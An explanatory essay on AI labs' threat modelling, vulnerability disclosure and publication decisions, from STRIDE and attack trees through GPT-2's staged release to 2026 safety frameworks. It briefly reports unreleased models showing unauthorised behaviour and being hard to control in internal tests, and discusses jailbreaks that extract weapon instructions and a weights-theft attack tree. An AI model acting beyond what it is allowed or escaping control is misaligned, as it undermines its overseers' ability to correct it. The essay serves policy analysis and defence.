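# How AI labs handle threat modelling, disclosure and risk prioritisation for catastrophic risks

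## Where threat modelling, vulnerability disclosure and open publication come from

AI labs are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable AI models. These models could cause catastrophic harm or help somebody else cause it, so each lab has to choose which harms to plan for and work out how each could happen. When somebody finds a flaw in a model or its protections, the lab also has to decide whom to tell and when.

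Catastrophic risks are risks of very large harm, such as mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage, though companies and laws set the exact threshold differently. Two common examples are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon and a model that acts against its developers' intentions on a large scale.

Labs took their methods for these decisions mostly from two older fields. Information security, the work of protecting computers and data from attackers, supplied threat models, disclosure deadlines and severity scores. Academic machine learning supplied most of the researchers, who brought the habit of publishing quickly and in full. The two fields differ on secrecy and train people to look for different kinds of problems.

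### Threat modelling in information security

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, by what steps, and what would stop it. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Braiterman and Shostack, reduces the exercise to four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. A security engineer usually answers the second question by naming what needs protecting, who might attack it and how they could do so. The answer to the third is a list of controls, such as passwords, locks or logs.

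Two tools from 1999 still shape how engineers do this. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, a memo for Microsoft's product teams, introduced STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat:

- spoofing (posing as another user)
- tampering with data
- repudiation (acting in a way that nobody can later prove)
- information disclosure
- denial of service (making a system unusable)
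- elevation of privilege (gaining powers over the system that the user should not have)

A team was to go through the list while the product was still being designed. The memo also distinguishes three terms that people tend to confuse. A threat is something bad that could happen to the system, a vulnerability is the weakness that makes it possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the weakness. For example, the possibility that an outsider could read a confidential file is a threat, and loose permissions on the file are a vulnerability. STRIDE sorts threats only roughly, and a Microsoft engineer acknowledges in *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* that the categories overlap a good deal. But each category has its own set of remedies, so an engineer who has sorted a threat has a fair idea of how to treat it.

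The second tool is the attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it underneath, then splits each way into smaller steps. Some branches are alternatives (OR), and others are steps that the attacker must all complete (AND). If each step has a cost, the cost of reaching the goal can be calculated from the bottom of the tree up. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

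Suppose a company keeps the design of an unreleased product in one file on a server, and a rival wants a copy. For an AI lab, the file might hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The prices below are invented. The last column shows the situation after the company gives staff physical security keys, which make the second login check much harder to defeat.

| Way to get the file | Steps | Cost at first | Cost with security keys |
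|---|---|---|---|
| Use an employee's account | Trick the employee out of a password ($2,000) AND defeat the second login check ($8,000, later $70,000) | $10,000 | $72,000 |
| Bribe an administrator | One payment | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Exploit a flaw in the server's software | Buy a working attack | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Steal the disk | Enter the building ($30,000) AND break the disk's encryption ($100,000) | $130,000 | $130,000 |

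At first, the file costs $10,000 to steal. The keys add $62,000 to the cost of the first route, but only $30,000 to the cost of the theft, because the rival can bribe an administrator instead. A rival with $25,000 can no longer afford the theft, but one with $50,000 still can. Better keys would not raise the cost any further, so the company should now look at its administrators. Software helps less here. Kohnfelder and Garg thought a product could do very little once an administrator turned rogue, and left the matter to policies and procedures. One such policy would be to require two people to approve any copy of the file.

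The same exercise often shows that people worry about the wrong branch. Schneier drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts e-mail. Users argued about the length of the encryption key, but he concluded that it hardly mattered, because recording a victim's keystrokes would be far cheaper than breaking the encryption. A tree contains only the attacks that somebody thought of, so he advised passing it to a second person and returning to it over months.

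### Full, private and coordinated disclosure

Threat modelling is mostly done before anything has gone wrong. Eventually somebody finds an actual vulnerability, and often that person works for neither the vendor (the company that makes the product) nor its customers. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the finder as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

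Security researchers have argued for decades over how to disclose flaws. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything at once, with little or no warning to the vendor, and often includes a proof of concept (sample code that demonstrates the attack). Under private handling, the finder and the vendor keep the flaw to themselves, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports the flaw privately, proposes a date for both to publish, and negotiates that date with the vendor. The period of silence before publication is called the embargo. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* notes that security researchers tend to favour full disclosure and that vendors sometimes prefer no disclosure. It also rejects the older label "responsible disclosure" as too vague, because a researcher could think that telling the vendor was enough, when the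 point is to get users a fix.

In October 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice of publishing flaws "information anarchy" and argued that everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. Schneier (2001) replied the next month, describing Microsoft as the leader of a campaign to restrict such information. His more lasting argument, in *Debating Full Disclosure*, is that warning the vendor first, which had become normal procedure and which he thought a good idea, works only as long as full disclosure remains a threat. A vendor that knows a flaw will never become public has little reason to spend money on it. Microsoft later moved to a middle position between secrecy and full disclosure, which its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* presented as a new way for the company to deal with researchers.

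Since 1988, CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has acted as a go-between for people who find software flaws and the affected vendors. It receives reports, puts the two sides in touch, and publishes notes on the flaws and their remedies. A go-between is most useful when many companies' products contain the same faulty component, because the finder may not know all of the companies. CERT/CC argues that coordination strikes a balance, since users deserve to know about defects in what they bought, but releasing details before a remedy exists exposes them to attack.

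Negotiation doesn't settle what happens when a vendor is slow to fix a flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software from Google and other companies, therefore sets a fixed deadline. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the vendor 90 days to issue a fix. If there is no fix by then, the team publishes the details anyway. If the vendor fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days to give users time to install the fix. For example, the details of a flaw fixed on day 47 are published on day 77. A vendor that needs slightly longer than 90 days can get a 14-day extension. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor has seven days instead of 90.

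Google Project Zero (2019) says the team set the deadline because its researchers were disappointed with coordinated disclosure, which they had followed for over a decade. Many fixes had taken more than six months, and some never came. The team uses "coordinated disclosure" to mean that the vendor always sets the date, while CERT/CC uses it to mean a negotiated date, so the two disagree less than it appears. By July 2025 the team had reported 2,131 flaws under the deadline and published 95 of them without a fix, so vendors had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. Google had extended the deadline in ten cases, once to 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

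These numbers are good evidence that vendors respond to deadlines, but weaker evidence that users are safer. Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because a typical report covers only one step in a longer attack, and anyone who can build the rest could probably have managed without the report. This is an informed judgement by the people who run the policy, and it depends on the flaw being only one step. They also concede that some vendors fix Project Zero's reports ahead of reports that carry no deadline. Part of the speed may therefore come from delaying fixes for other researchers' flaws, some of which may have been more dangerous.

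The policy has kept changing in minor ways. Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team publishes the vendor, the product and the date the 90 days end within about a week of reporting a flaw, but nothing about the flaw itself. The 90-day deadline remains in place, and the list in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* shows that Apple has until 28 January 2027 to deal with flaws reported on 30 October 2026.

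The compromise gave vendors time to write a fix before attackers had the details, but they could no longer keep a flaw secret indefinitely. Researchers gave up the right to publish on the day of discovery. In exchange, they got a date after which they could publish and take the credit, and vendors had a reason to answer their emails.

### Bounties and severity scores

Some vendors also pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities, through programmes called bug bounties. A chronology from the University of Fribourg dates the first to 10 October 1995, when Netscape offered rewards for bugs in a test version of its web browser. According to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*, $500 remained roughly the standard prize until 2010, when Google offered up to $1,337 and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, went to $3,000.

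Bounties gave finders a legitimate buyer, but they also let vendors set the terms. Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything*, a report based on interviews with hackers, describe the work as piecework, in which hackers are paid per bug, on conditions that vary widely between companies, and bear the risk of finding nothing. The conditions can include non-disclosure agreements, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say have spread through bounty programmes. They contrast these agreements with the older norm, an embargo of a few months during which the researcher could still warn other affected parties. If Schneier is right about what motivates vendors, an agreement with no end date removes the threat of publication that made them act quickly.

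A vendor with hundreds of vulnerability reports and limited staff must decide which to handle first. Vendors usually use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores each flaw from 0 to 10. In the current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical. FIRST, a non-profit association for security response teams, maintains the system. The US government's National Vulnerability Database applies it to published flaws, as described in *Vulnerability Metrics*.

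The database's page warns that CVSS is "not a measure of risk", because the database scores only the innate features of a flaw. The score leaves out whether attackers are currently using the flaw and what it would do to a particular organisation. A critical flaw on a machine that holds nothing of value and has no internet connection may deserve less attention than a medium one on the payroll server. When a vendor withholds details, the database's staff assume the worst case, and a flaw with no public details gets a 10. That is a defensible rule for missing information, but it means that a 10 can reflect either a severe flaw or a lack of information.

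### How machine learning publishes

Academic machine learning developed different customs. Researchers commonly post a paper on a public server as soon as they finish it, often months before a conference reviews it. Many also release their code, and sometimes the trained model, so that others can repeat the work and build on it. They measure progress on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a common score. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the best known for years. Credit goes to whoever first shows a new method or a better result, so a researcher who waits three months may lose it to another group that publishes the same idea.

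Open publication has worked very well for science. Errors come to light quickly, and a student with a modest computer can start from last month's best method. Security researchers are used to openness too, as Schneier's essays show, but they normally report a flaw privately and wait for it to be repaired before publishing a full account. A machine-learning paper usually has no such first stage, because it describes a method, with no product to repair or vendor to warn. A reader who wants to reproduce a result also needs exactly the details that a cautious security researcher would hold back until users were safe.

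One case at CERT/CC shows how the customs of vulnerability disclosure and open publication can fail to fit together. Coordinated disclosure assumes that some party owns a flaw and can fix it, but no such party existed for the flaw that CERT/CC published as VU#425163. The flaw affects classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes, when they are trained by gradient descent. In this standard training method, a program adjusts the model's numbers in many small steps, each of which reduces its errors. Classifiers trained this way can be fooled by adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to produce a wrong answer. After publishing the vulnerability, CERT/CC asked whom it should coordinate with. The inventors of gradient descent had deployed nothing, and another paper from them would not repair any system already in use. Nobody could list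 the companies that had deployed such models, because outsiders could not tell which products contained one.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, turn this kind of difficulty into a general test for when publication makes the world safer. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The attackers who gain most are those skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. They also ask whether a good defence exists and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. The test tends to favour disclosing software flaws, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and it spreads over the internet almost automatically.

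Disclosure helps defenders less in other fields than in software. Some viruses resist every attempt at a vaccine, so a paper on how to make such a virus may help attackers without giving defenders anything to act on. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, but landlords would have to physically replace their locks to fix the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers had adopted the conclusions of computer security without checking whether the same conditions held, as in the 2019 dispute over OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They expect openness to bring weaker security benefits in AI than in software. Their argument seems right about misuse, but it leaves out the other benefits of open science, which could still outweigh the harm in a given case.

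### Which risks each field notices

The customs of a field also affect which risks its members notice. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares AI safety researchers with AI security researchers. Safety researchers, who come largely from machine learning, study the harm a system might do to the world. They have traditionally thought first of accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, a biased or toxic answer or, in the long run, perhaps a system that nobody controls. Security researchers study how an adversary might attack a system, for example by extracting private information from it or poisoning its training data.

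The difference has a mathematical form. Someone who worries about accidents tries to make the average loss small over the situations that normally arise:

minimise over *m*: average of *L*(*m*, *x*), for inputs *x* drawn from ordinary use,

where *m* is the model and *L* is the loss, a number for how badly it behaves on an input. Someone who worries about attackers assumes that an opponent chooses the input:

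minimise over *m*: the largest *L*(*m*, *x*), for any input *x* the opponent can produce.

Average and worst-case measures of safety can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests 9,999 times out of 10,000. That is an excellent average, but it may be close to worthless against an attacker, who needs to find only one wording that works and can then use it every time. Public benchmarks normally report averages, so a field that rewards benchmark scores will tend to miss this problem.

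Qi and colleagues use the distinction to explain an argument about jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its safeguards should block. Critics had pointed out that the bomb instructions people extracted from models were naive and would not work, so no one was in danger. A security researcher replies that the safeguard still failed, and that the next model's instructions may be better. I do not think either side is simply mistaken, because the critics are talking about present harm and the researcher is talking about a broken control.

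People trained in security can study a safeguard for years without asking how bad the harm it is meant to prevent would be, and they don't usually consider accidents that involve no attacker. People with a background in engineering may not have a realistic view of attackers either. CERT/CC found that makers of internet-connected household devices routinely underestimated how hostile the internet would be to their products, and it expected AI developers to make the same mistake.

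### Likelihood times severity

To choose among harms, planners in almost any field start by calculating risk as likelihood times severity. If a company estimates a 5% chance each year of losing its secret file, with damage of $2 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The chance of a stolen laptop may be 50%, but if the theft costs $10,000, the expected loss is only $5,000 a year, so the company should protect the file first. The method works well enough for laptop thefts and burglaries because insurers and police have counted thousands of them.

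Nobody has such a count for a catastrophe that has never happened, and a planner can infer little from a clean record. If a disaster has a fixed yearly chance *p* and years are independent, the probability of ten years without one is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 26%. Ten quiet years are therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a disaster about every four years on average. AI's record is short, and the models change from year to year, so the chance will not have stayed fixed.

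A planner can try to estimate an attack's likelihood from the steps in a threat model. If an attack needs four steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the attack has about a 6% chance of succeeding. If each step has a 10% chance, the attack has a 0.01% chance. Two sensible experts could easily differ that much on each step, and their final estimates would then differ by a factor of more than 600. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent. A capable AI model might help with all four at once, in which case the product is too low.

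Severity is hardly easier to estimate, because the number of deaths in an epidemic that has not occurred depends on how governments and hospitals would respond. Even with perfect numbers, the formula gives a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths the same weight as ten certain deaths. Many people would reject that because a society can recover from ten deaths but perhaps not from ten million.

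Attack trees partly make up for the lack of past attacks to study. An analyst can investigate how much money, skill and equipment an attack would take even if nobody has ever tried it, and a defender can then work out which attackers have those resources. This identifies who could carry out the attack, but not who would want to. The method also assumes an attacker with a budget, and there is no such budget to estimate when the harm starts with the model's own behaviour.

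## The dispute over publishing AI research and models, 2019 to 2026

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Machine-learning researchers were used to getting the model along with the paper. Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, wrote in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that no AI lab had previously refused to open-source its work in the name of safety. The argument that followed was largely about whether the disclosure customs of information security suit AI models.

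### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The model could continue a prompt fairly coherently for several paragraphs, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses OpenAI had in mind: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the training data, training code and full model's weights. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

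OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such models. In May it adopted a schedule it called staged release, under which it would publish a family of models from smallest to largest and look for misuse after each step. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, describes the pauses as time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

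| Month in 2019 | Parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | Technical report, a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

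OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models. The last release came on 5 November, according to Synced (2019).

Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The company took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning has some merit, since the 774-million model was already public. But OpenAI's original worry was about deceptive text at scale, and a credibility score for single passages doesn't measure how cheaply someone could produce a million of them.

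Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2, training it further on a narrower set of texts, to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. This showed that extremists could use the model, but it did not show that any had done so.

OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2 model's text, but OpenAI had estimated in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%. At 95%, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose that machines wrote 1,000 of a website's 100,000 posts. A detector that misjudges 5% of each kind would flag 950 machine-written posts and 4,950 posts by people. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag 999 machine-written posts and only 99 by people.

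In November 2019, on the day it released the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This is weak evidence for either side, because staged release may have worked or GPT-2 may have been harmless from the start. Nobody had yet had a chance to misuse the official version of the full model, either.

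Other groups soon replicated GPT-2 despite OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five of them. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that a partial release was futile. CSET's *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication norms in the AI research community* recounts that another researcher, Conor Leahy, announced he would publish a replica in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and others. Several other developers copied OpenAI's staged release. By November, however, larger models than GPT-2 were public, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release mainly to give the field a full test case.

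### What academic researchers objected to

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that people in AI policy mostly welcomed the decision, while many machine-learning researchers suspected a bid for publicity and complained that they could not verify the work. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, told The Verge that withholding models put academics "at a big disadvantage" (interview reposted in The Lowdown Blog's *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, 2019). She argued that such models require expensive computing power and data, so other researchers lose out when a well-funded lab withholds its results.

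Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that training a copy of GPT-2 would cost about $50,000 for a month's rental of 80 graphics processors, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Somebody willing to wait ten months could do it for around $20,000. Withholding the model would therefore stop small organisations and many of the people who might build defences, but not a foreign government running a disinformation campaign, which Howard thought was the most likely abuser.

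Still, Howard saw value in a couple of months' warning. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that becomes known or used before anyone has had time to prepare, and he did not want zero-days to become acceptable in AI. He reached no conclusion on whether OpenAI should release the model.

Zhang was more confident. He separated destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, from deceptive ones, such as fake photographs. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, because knowing about a nuclear weapon does not protect anyone from fallout, but that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. His example was Photoshop, which made faking photographs easy without doing the damage people feared, because everyone learned that photographs could be fake. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published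 in The Gradient, countered that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Zhang did accept a short delay for an especially dangerous result, provided that the lab committed to a release date. Such a commitment resembles the deadline that Google's Project Zero gives to software vendors. In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, so outsiders had no release date to hold it to.

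Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI's delay on the grounds that language models were not dangerous. When his own team later published one without delay, he wrote that such models did carry dangers and that researchers therefore needed access to them. Either view can be defended, but he favoured publication both times, so his position probably did not depend on an estimate of the danger.

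### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe, who recount Socher's change of argument, noticed that both sides borrowed from computer security. OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from that field, and the critics took the idea that secrecy protects nobody. Shevlane and Dafoe themselves propose judging publication by whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway and could use it, and whether a defence exists and can spread.

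Attackers might discover the knowledge themselves or learn it from one another. Researchers often add that another group will soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this from the decision because everyone in a field could use it as an excuse. They think a researcher should ask what the whole field ought to do. The risk of publishing also depends on whether attackers read research, and how much money and skill they would still need afterwards. Even defensive work can help them, because a forger can learn what to avoid from a paper on detecting fake text.

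The ideas, code and trained weights in a release help different people. An original idea is most useful to experts who nearly had it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it, and weights help people who cannot afford to train the model. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2's weights therefore mainly affected this last group, as Howard had also concluded.

Defenders benefit from a warning if they did not already know of the danger and if the warning leads more people to work on a remedy. How much they benefit depends heavily on how far the remedy spreads, as the following example with invented figures shows.

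Suppose there are 1,000 exposed systems, and attackers hit 5% of them a year. A researcher publishes the flaw with a fix. The publicity triples the attack rate on systems that remain exposed.

| Situation | Systems still exposed | Yearly attack rate | Systems attacked in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Publication, fix protects 90% | 100 | 15% | 15 |
| Publication, fix protects 20% | 800 | 15% | 120 |

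If publication multiplies the attack rate by *k* and the fix protects a fraction *f* of systems, publication reduces attacks when

(1 − *f*) × *k* < 1.

If the attack rate triples, the fix must protect more than two-thirds of the systems. If the rate rises by only a fifth because most attackers already knew of the flaw, the fix must protect more than one-sixth.

If the 90% fix arrives six months after publication, attackers hit an average of 75 systems in the first half of the year and 7.5 in the second. The total, 82.5, is worse than if the researcher had said nothing for a year. If the researcher stays silent until the fix is ready, and attackers learn nothing in the meantime, the total falls to 32.5. An embargo is therefore useful, but only if somebody is preparing a fix.

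Software flaws often resemble the 90% row of the table. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that misuse of AI will more often resemble the 20% row, because it tends to exploit social habits. They describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which engineers can't patch. Telling the public to be more sceptical also does some harm, since people who distrust everything they read will distrust true reports too. This is a good answer to Zhang's Photoshop example, though it doesn't show that the harm would be large.

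Automatic detection is not a simple fix either. When the makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news, filtered its articles through their detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Detecting faked voices might also require someone to monitor ordinary telephone calls. In some cases the main defender would be a company such as Facebook, which employs many AI researchers and could have made the discovery itself. A less expert attacker would then learn more from publication than the defender would.

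Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in "a significant fraction of cases". They reason from general features of the technology and do not measure attacks, so the size of that fraction is unknown. Their argument that publication can do harm is more convincing for some catastrophic risks than it was for GPT-2. They give the example of uranium enrichment, where a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

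### The case for openness

Critics of secrecy can concede that hiding a system may slow an attacker, as *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025) does in its comparison of transparency in computer security and AI. Security by obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy captured it, and security researchers gradually extended his principle to other systems.

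Their main reason is that relying on secrecy may lead the people who build a system to believe it is safe when it is not. An attacker may find a flaw even if nobody has published it. If the builders publish the design, outsiders can find mistakes that the staff missed, and other designers can avoid repeating them. NIST, the US standards agency, holds competitions in which candidate encryption methods must be fully public, so that anybody can try to break them before they come into wide use.

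Publishing a threat model helps in a similar way. When builders state which attacks a system does not resist and what they have assumed, others can notice when an assumption fails. The paper finds that AI researchers have done much more to define what their systems guarantee than what those systems do not guarantee. It also argues that people often cannot avoid systems such as online banking or automated welfare decisions and cannot inspect them, so they depend on outside experts to do so.

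This is a strong argument for publishing designs, tests and known failures, but a weaker one for publishing a model's weights, because anyone who has a dangerous model's weights has the model itself, and the developer cannot take it back. The paper does not recommend disclosing every detail, and it favours telling the affected parties before the public. It also cites Schneier's caveat that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix the bugs promptly. Much of the apparent conflict with Shevlane and Dafoe disappears once the question is exactly what a lab should publish.

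### Proposals for review before publication

If the answer varies by case, someone has to decide each one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose which outsiders get early access to a model. When the lab chooses, auditors may worry about losing access if they report something unflattering.

By 2023 the labs were publishing less. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* (Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, 2023) noted that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had said the culture of open publication might need to end. Anthropic said it rarely published research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction.

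Wasil and colleagues proposed that each lab create a catastrophic risk review board, with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would assess a paper or model before release and recommend that the lab's leaders publish all, part or none of it. Each lab would decide whether the recommendation was binding. Wasil and colleagues estimated that, at the publication rates of the time, only three to ten major decisions would need a full review, and they suggested a limit of perhaps two weeks for each. Researchers would also complete a questionnaire on how their work could be misused and whether it might intensify competition between labs.

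Another proposal addressed researchers' desire for credit, which is a strong reason to publish quickly. A lab would store a sensitive finding in a private, time-stamped archive and publish it when another group published something similar or, if the lab chose, after a set period. Robert Hooke similarly announced his law of springs as an anagram in the seventeenth century, so that he could later prove he had been first without revealing the law at the time.

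The proposal acknowledges that board members might fear retaliation if they opposed a paper their bosses wanted to publish, and that researchers might fill in the questionnaire as a formality. A board drawn entirely from a lab's own staff does little to reduce the fear of retaliation.

No lab is publicly known to have adopted the full proposal. DeepMind already had the nearest equivalent, an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to discuss projects, papers and collaborations. Unlike that committee, the proposed boards would have concentrated on long-term catastrophic risks.

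### What labs publish and withhold in 2025 and 2026

DeepMind tightened its review of papers, reportedly for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported the stricter vetting, citing seven current and former scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind replied that researchers learned early in the process what they could publish, which saved them wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year (summarised in joshuaberkowitz.us, *Shifting Tides*).

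The restrictions reportedly covered unfavourable findings as well as valuable methods. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says that the company held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models, along with work on weaknesses in OpenAI's. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers on flaws in other companies' systems so as not to appear hostile. One researcher called a ban on publishing "a career killer". These accounts come from people who may have had grievances, but they describe a commercial embargo that protects the company imposing it, whether or not anyone is working on a fix, while an embargo in information security gives a vendor time to prepare one.

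Labs routinely publish system cards, which report a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, but not always on time. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without one. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises to the US government and international bodies. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told the magazine that nobody would accept a car or an aeroplane if its maker said it would look into safety later. In August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust over the delay (Nolan, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*, 2025).

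Labs also do safety research they never publish. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on risks such as biological weapons and self-harm, but that most of this work "isn't published". He thought OpenAI should do more to publicise it. The Vanguard's *Balancing Act* presents his remark alongside a complaint by Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working on safety at OpenAI, that xAI had released its Grok model without a system card.

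Labs may leave safety research unpublished for ordinary reasons. Writing a paper takes weeks, and many results are too minor to justify it. A full account of how to get round a model's safeguards could help attackers. Some methods that make a model safer also make it more useful, so a lab may not want to share them with competitors. A lab that reports alarming behaviour by its own model can also expect bad press that a silent rival avoids. Outsiders usually cannot tell which reason applied. While the research is unpublished, another lab may repeat the work or release a model without the protection it offers.

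In 2026 labs also withheld whole models and restricted access to some with strong cyber abilities. In September OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

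Labs sometimes publish the output of a model they have withheld. An unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* (2026). Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it, which is not true of a lab's claim that the model is under control.

OpenAI has also moved towards disclosure in one respect. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits across the industry in an essay that included figures on the company's progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), a weak source apart from the posts it reproduces, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as hoping that this transparency would help the field agree on limits.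 In 2019 OpenAI had presented withholding information as the cautious choice, but it is hard for competitors to agree to limit something they each keep secret.

The dispute over GPT-2 was also based on the assumption that the danger came from outsiders who might get hold of the model. Two days after Pachocki's essay, Axios cited more than two dozen people who described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that were difficult to control even in internal tests. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

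## How safety frameworks build threat scenarios and thresholds, from 2023

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, deciding on each one after seeing how the previous one had gone. From 2023, the labs began to write rules for models they had not yet built, and published them in safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. A framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, such as filters, monitoring or tighter security. The company promises to hold back a model that reaches a threshold until those safeguards are in place.

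A company that waits until a model is finished to set thresholds has to judge the danger after spending the money to build it, often when a competitor is about to release something similar. Companies can promise caution more easily before anyone knows what it will cost. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives another reason to set thresholds in advance, which is that companies can avoid paying for safeguards while models are still harmless, without adding them too late. The forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

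### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the idea to METR itself, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Anthropic was the first company to adopt it, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 19 September 2023.

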